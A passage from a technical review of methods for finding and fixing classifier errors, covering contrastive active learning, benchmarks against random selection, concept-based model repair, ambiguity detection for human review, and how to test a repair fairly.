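|---|---|---|
| What must be similar | Explanations | The network's representations |
| What must differ | Predicted labels | Predicted probabilities |
| What each input is compared with | Other inputs in the explained sample | Labelled examples |
| How it ranks the pool | Along one combined direction | With a separate score for each text |
| Main computing cost | Explaining the sample | Running the network on the whole pool |

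Separate scores let CAL pick texts from several problem areas at once, which a single direction can't do reliably. But CAL always finds k neighbours, even for a text that resembles nothing in the labelled set. Margatina and colleagues mention that it might therefore select outliers, and they suggest accounting for the distance to the neighbours.

The tests of CAL covered seven datasets and used BERT, a pre-trained language network retrained in every round. The labelled set started at 1% of the data, and the labelling budget was 15% of the pool. CAL did best on three topic-classification datasets and slightly better than entropy sampling on three others. On the film reviews in SST-2, most methods performed about the same.

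CAL's advantage sometimes carried over to a different kind of text. After training on SST-2, the CAL model was 79.0% accurate on the longer IMDB film reviews, compared with 76.3% for random selection and 75.4% for entropy sampling. After training on IMDB and testing on SST-2, entropy sampling scored 85.5% and CAL 85.0%, but the results varied too much between runs to tell which was better.

The researchers tested variants of the method on one news dataset. Labelling the texts with the lowest divergence instead of the highest didn't improve the model at all. Finding neighbours by word counts, or with a BERT network not yet trained for the task, also worked much worse than using the current model's representations. This is indirect evidence against Nguyen and Ghose's retrieval step, which compares the inputs' own features.

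One of Margatina and colleagues' explanations for CAL's success looks doubtful. They report that CAL selected the most representative texts, with a score of 2.69 compared with 1.85 for random selection. But they define a text's density as one divided by its average distance from its nearest neighbours, and a batch's representativeness as one divided by the average density, so a higher score means that the texts are further from their neighbours. Unless the formula is a misprint, CAL selected more unusual texts than random selection did.

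### Does selection beat chance?

Ghose and Nguyen's 2024 comparison, which included CAL, covered 350 combinations of dataset, model, strategy and batch size. They ran each combination three times and compared the strategies with random selection at various numbers of labels, up to 5,000. The last column is the average change in macro-F1 relative to random selection.

| Results for | Comparisons worse than random | Average change |
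|---|---|---|
| All strategies and models | 51.8% | −0.74% |
| CAL | 55.6% | −1.07% |
| Margin sampling | 38.5% | −0.25% |
| RoBERTa, with all strategies | 7.7% | +1.01% |

Ghose and Nguyen retrained all of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, in each round. For their other models, they trained only a simple classifier on top of fixed text representations. CAL's good results also came from a fully retrained network, so the two papers are compatible. The choice of model affected the gains more than the choice of strategy. Ghose and Nguyen suspect that a fully retrained network is better at identifying informative examples, but they can't rule out an effect of RoBERTa's particular pre-training.

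They also found that active learning was least reliable when there were few labels, which is when it should help most. With more labels, it did worse than random selection less often, but mainly because all the methods were converging on the same result. A developer can't easily find out in advance whether active learning will beat random selection, because comparing them requires the labels that active learning is supposed to save.

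More recent results on other tasks are just as mixed. *ALPET* (2025), on finding Wikipedia sentences that need citations in languages with little training data, reports that several strategies beat random selection only in specific cases and three others did not beat it at any sample size. In *Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation* (2025), a medical study, random selection gave the largest improvement with 4 to 32 training samples, and the other strategies were better with 64 and 128. *Learning What Can Be Picked* (2026), on fruit-picking robots, found that active selection generally beat random selection once the starting set had 30 to 50 labels. Its lead was largest in the early rounds, whereas in the medical study the other strategies led only at the larger sample sizes.

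Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, argue that such contradictions come from the many settings that differ between experiments. Their study covered 4.6 million combinations of settings, and they report that even a strategy's particular implementation had a surprising influence. They also describe an attempt to repeat an earlier benchmark, in which over half the strategies had no significant advantage over random selection.

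Margin sampling was the most reliable strategy in Ghose and Nguyen's tests. But *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites a comparison of seven strategies for labelling environmental sound recordings. Margin sampling was the only one that never beat random selection. A developer can limit the risk by using part of the labelling budget for the flagged kind of input and the rest for randomly chosen inputs. The random inputs also let the developer estimate how common the problem is.

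### Changing the model through concepts

Some repairs change how the model uses what it already knows. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, do this for image classifiers with a concept bottleneck model, which first scores an image for readable descriptions such as "shade of purple" and then predicts the class from those scores. The procedure has five steps:

1. Count. The program counts how often the network mistakes one class for another on validation images and selects the most confused classes.
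2. Describe. It extracts visual patterns from inside the network and scores how well they match descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the dataset.
3. Imitate. A simple concept model learns to reproduce the network's predictions for the confused classes.
4. Remove. The program finds the concepts that do most to lower the correct class's score or raise a wrong one's, and sets their weights to zero.
5. Transfer. The network trains to match the edited concept model on the confused classes and its own earlier predictions on the others.

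In one example, a network mistook a sword lily for a bougainvillea partly because the centres of the two flowers look similar. After the program removed a concept describing the flower's centre, the importance of the matching visual pattern fell from 0.11 to 0.05, and the network classified the image correctly.

Xiong and colleagues tested three networks on five datasets and another three networks on three of those datasets. Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations, by 0.17 to 2.64 percentage points, and each network gained about one point on average. The gains shrank sharply when they applied the method to all classes instead of only the most confused ones.

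Only part of this gain depends on choosing the right concepts. The researchers also removed concepts at random for two networks and three datasets. Across these six tests, the full method raised accuracy by an average of 0.72 points, and random removal by 0.30. Random removal may help because the transfer step trains the network on validation images it hadn't trained on before. Training the original network on those images and their labels in the ordinary way would be a useful additional control.

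The method also seems to affect predictions outside the confused classes. On a flower dataset, it corrected 34, 59 and 51 test images for three networks, but 9, 20 and 23 of these had nothing to do with those classes. Xiong and colleagues don't report how many previously correct predictions became wrong. They also tried several limits on the number of concepts to remove and kept the best, which would inflate the gains if they chose it by test accuracy.

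This method starts from known errors between classes, so it needs labelled validation data. Conflicting pairs could help identify which classes to examine before much of the data has labels, but nobody appears to have tested them with this method.

### Sending cases to a person

If a case is borderline, retraining may only move it across the threshold. Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026), in *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, propose a way to find predictions that a person should review. They train 25 similar models on different random samples of the training data. For each input, they create 99 nearby artificial versions by mixing its features with those of its neighbours. Every model then predicts a label for the original and each artificial version.

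Model-space consistency measures how far the models agree with one another on each version of the input. Feature-space consistency measures how far each model gives the same label to all the versions. Both use a correction for chance:

consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose ten university admissions models assess several versions of one application. Five models accept every version, and the other five reject every version. Of the 45 pairs of models, 20 agree, so the observed agreement is 0.44. With the labels evenly split, chance agreement is 0.5, which makes the model-space consistency −0.11. The feature-space consistency is 1, because no model changes its answer between versions. If all ten models instead accepted the same 50 versions and rejected the other 50, the model-space consistency would be 1 and the feature-space consistency about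 −0.01.

Singh and colleagues divide inputs into four groups, with a cut-off of 0.5 for each score. They suggest the following responses when a group accounts for much of a dataset:

| Models agree | Each model is stable nearby | Likely situation | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The prediction is robust | None |
| No | Yes | The models put the boundary in different places | Label more examples in the disputed region, or constrain the models more |
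| Yes | No | The models agree on a boundary that runs close to the input | Add features or collect targeted data; the case may be borderline |
| No | No | Both problems at once | Human review, plus a check of the labels and class definitions |

Singh and colleagues propose these responses but don't test them. In a heart failure dataset, all the ambiguous patients were in the group where the models agree but are unstable. The researchers recommend review by a clinician instead of retraining, although they acknowledge that the data may contain too few similar patients. For wine ratings, the middle scores of 5, 6 and 7 had many cases with both problems. The researchers suggest that broader classes, such as low, medium and high quality, might suit the task better.

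A developer could calculate both scores for each input in a conflicting pair. If both predictions are robust, the conflict probably doesn't come from an unstable boundary, and the explanation is more likely to be the problem. But robust predictions can still be wrong, because all 25 models may learn the same mistake from the same data. Predictions in the robust group were right 91% of the time on average, while accuracy in the other three groups was close to chance.

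The main evaluation withheld the most ambiguous predictions first and measured accuracy on the rest. Across 17 real datasets, the method ranked higher on average than self-consistency, a simpler measure of how often the models agree on the original input alone. It did better on 11 datasets and worse on six, and the difference was not statistically significant. Its average accuracy across different amounts of withholding was 0.90 on the heart-failure data, compared with 0.81 for self-consistency, but 0.91 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.97. The method did significantly better than random withholding. All the models were decision trees, and the method needs 2,500 predictions per input.

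The evaluation involved no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how accurately people would handle the withheld cases. Suppose a model is right about 90% of all cases, but only 55% of the most ambiguous tenth. Withholding that tenth raises the model's accuracy on the rest to about 94%, regardless of who handles the withheld cases. If reviewers get 80% of those right, the accuracy of the whole system rises to 92.5%. If they get only 55% right, it stays at 90%, even though the organisation has paid for the reviews.

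### A fair test

The developer should set aside the test data before searching for conflicts. Anyone who uses the test set to find a problem and then repairs the model will probably see an improvement on that set, even if the repair fails on new inputs. The hospital team inspected its first test set to find problems, so it would have needed data from other patients to measure a repair fairly.

The test should report results for the affected group as well as overall. Defining the group by a rule based on the inputs, such as "reviews that contain a negation", works well because the group then stays the same after retraining. The test should exclude the inputs that prompted the search, since almost any retraining would correct a few of them.

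If the repair involves new labels, the developer can train several versions from the same starting model, with the same number of labels and the same settings. They differ only in how the developer selects the examples:

| Selection | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Similar explanations, different predictions | The full method |
| Similar texts or representations, different predictions | Whether explanations add anything |
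| Random within the affected group | Whether it is enough to know which group has the problem |
| Random from the whole pool | Whether targeted selection helps at all |

If the full method does no better than random selection within the group, the investigation may still have been useful because it identified the group. If reading and checking pairs takes as long as labelling 50 examples, random selection should get 50 more labels for a fair comparison.

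Other repairs need their own controls. The control for correcting labels could be rechecking an equal number of randomly chosen labels, and the control for adding edited examples could be adding the same number of ordinary new ones.

*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* calls the lack of a random baseline a critical flaw and recommends publishing the full learning curves, which show performance at each number of labels. One summary of these curves divides the number of labels a strategy needs to reach a target performance by the number random selection needs. If the strategy needs 600 labels and random selection needs 800, the ratio is 0.75. This assumes that both eventually reach the same performance.

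The developer should also count the new errors a repair introduces. Suppose the old and new models classify the same 100 cases. If the new model corrects 15 errors and makes 5 new ones, a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.04. If it corrects 25 and makes 15 new ones, the net gain is also 10, but the p-value is about 0.15. The developer should also repeat the training, since a single run may do well by chance.

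*HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reports a test with several of these features. Its model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and it almost always predicts that the second sentence follows when it reuses words from the first. For example, given "The judge thanked the lawyer", such a model might predict that "The lawyer thanked the judge" follows.

The researchers picked five validation examples with suspicious word overlap and found the training examples that most affected the model's prediction for each. An expert rated how similar these were to the original five, and a program generated more synthetic variants of the higher-rated ones for further training. The controls used random starting examples, left out the ratings, or both. With 20 training examples per starting example, the accuracies on separate test sentences with overlapping words were:

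| Version | Second sentence follows | It doesn't follow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.6% | 1.0% | 50.3% |
| Chosen examples, with ratings | 92.7% | 20.8% | 56.7% |
| Chosen examples, no ratings | 99.3% | 3.8% | 51.5% |
| Random examples, with ratings | 98.1% | 2.1% | 50.1% |
| Random examples, no ratings | 98.1% | 2.4% | 50.3% |

The ratings helped only when the researchers had also chosen suitable starting examples. The repaired model gained 20 points on one class and lost about 7 on the other, a trade-off that the average alone would hide. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences changed little.

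The controls aren't perfect, because leaving out the ratings gave every example the top score, which usually meant more synthetic variants. Only one expert took part, and the repaired model still misclassified almost four-fifths of the difficult class. Even so, a test of a repair based on conflicting pairs could follow the same design.

### Fewer conflicts can be misleading

A lower count of conflicting pairs after a repair is not enough to show that the repair worked. Retraining changes the explanations as well as the predictions, so the counts before and after don't measure the same thing. Even a useless model that labels every input positive has no conflicting pairs.

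The count can also fall when no prediction changes. Doubling the starting score and every weight in the invented review classifier changes none of its labels. But the attributions double too, so the L1 distance between "The food was bad" and "The food was not bad" grows from 0.8 to 1.6. With a cutoff of 1.0, the pair no longer counts as a conflict. Real training can have a similar effect if it makes the model's scores more extreme.

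A more accurate model can have more conflicts. For example, if a network that gave every input the same label then learns exclusive-or, its accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, but the number of own-class conflicts among the four possible inputs also rises, from zero to four.

Adjusting the cutoff to the new scale of the attributions removes one source of error, but the explanations may still have changed in other ways. The developer can use the new count to decide what to read next, but should judge the repair by the repaired model's errors on the untouched test data.
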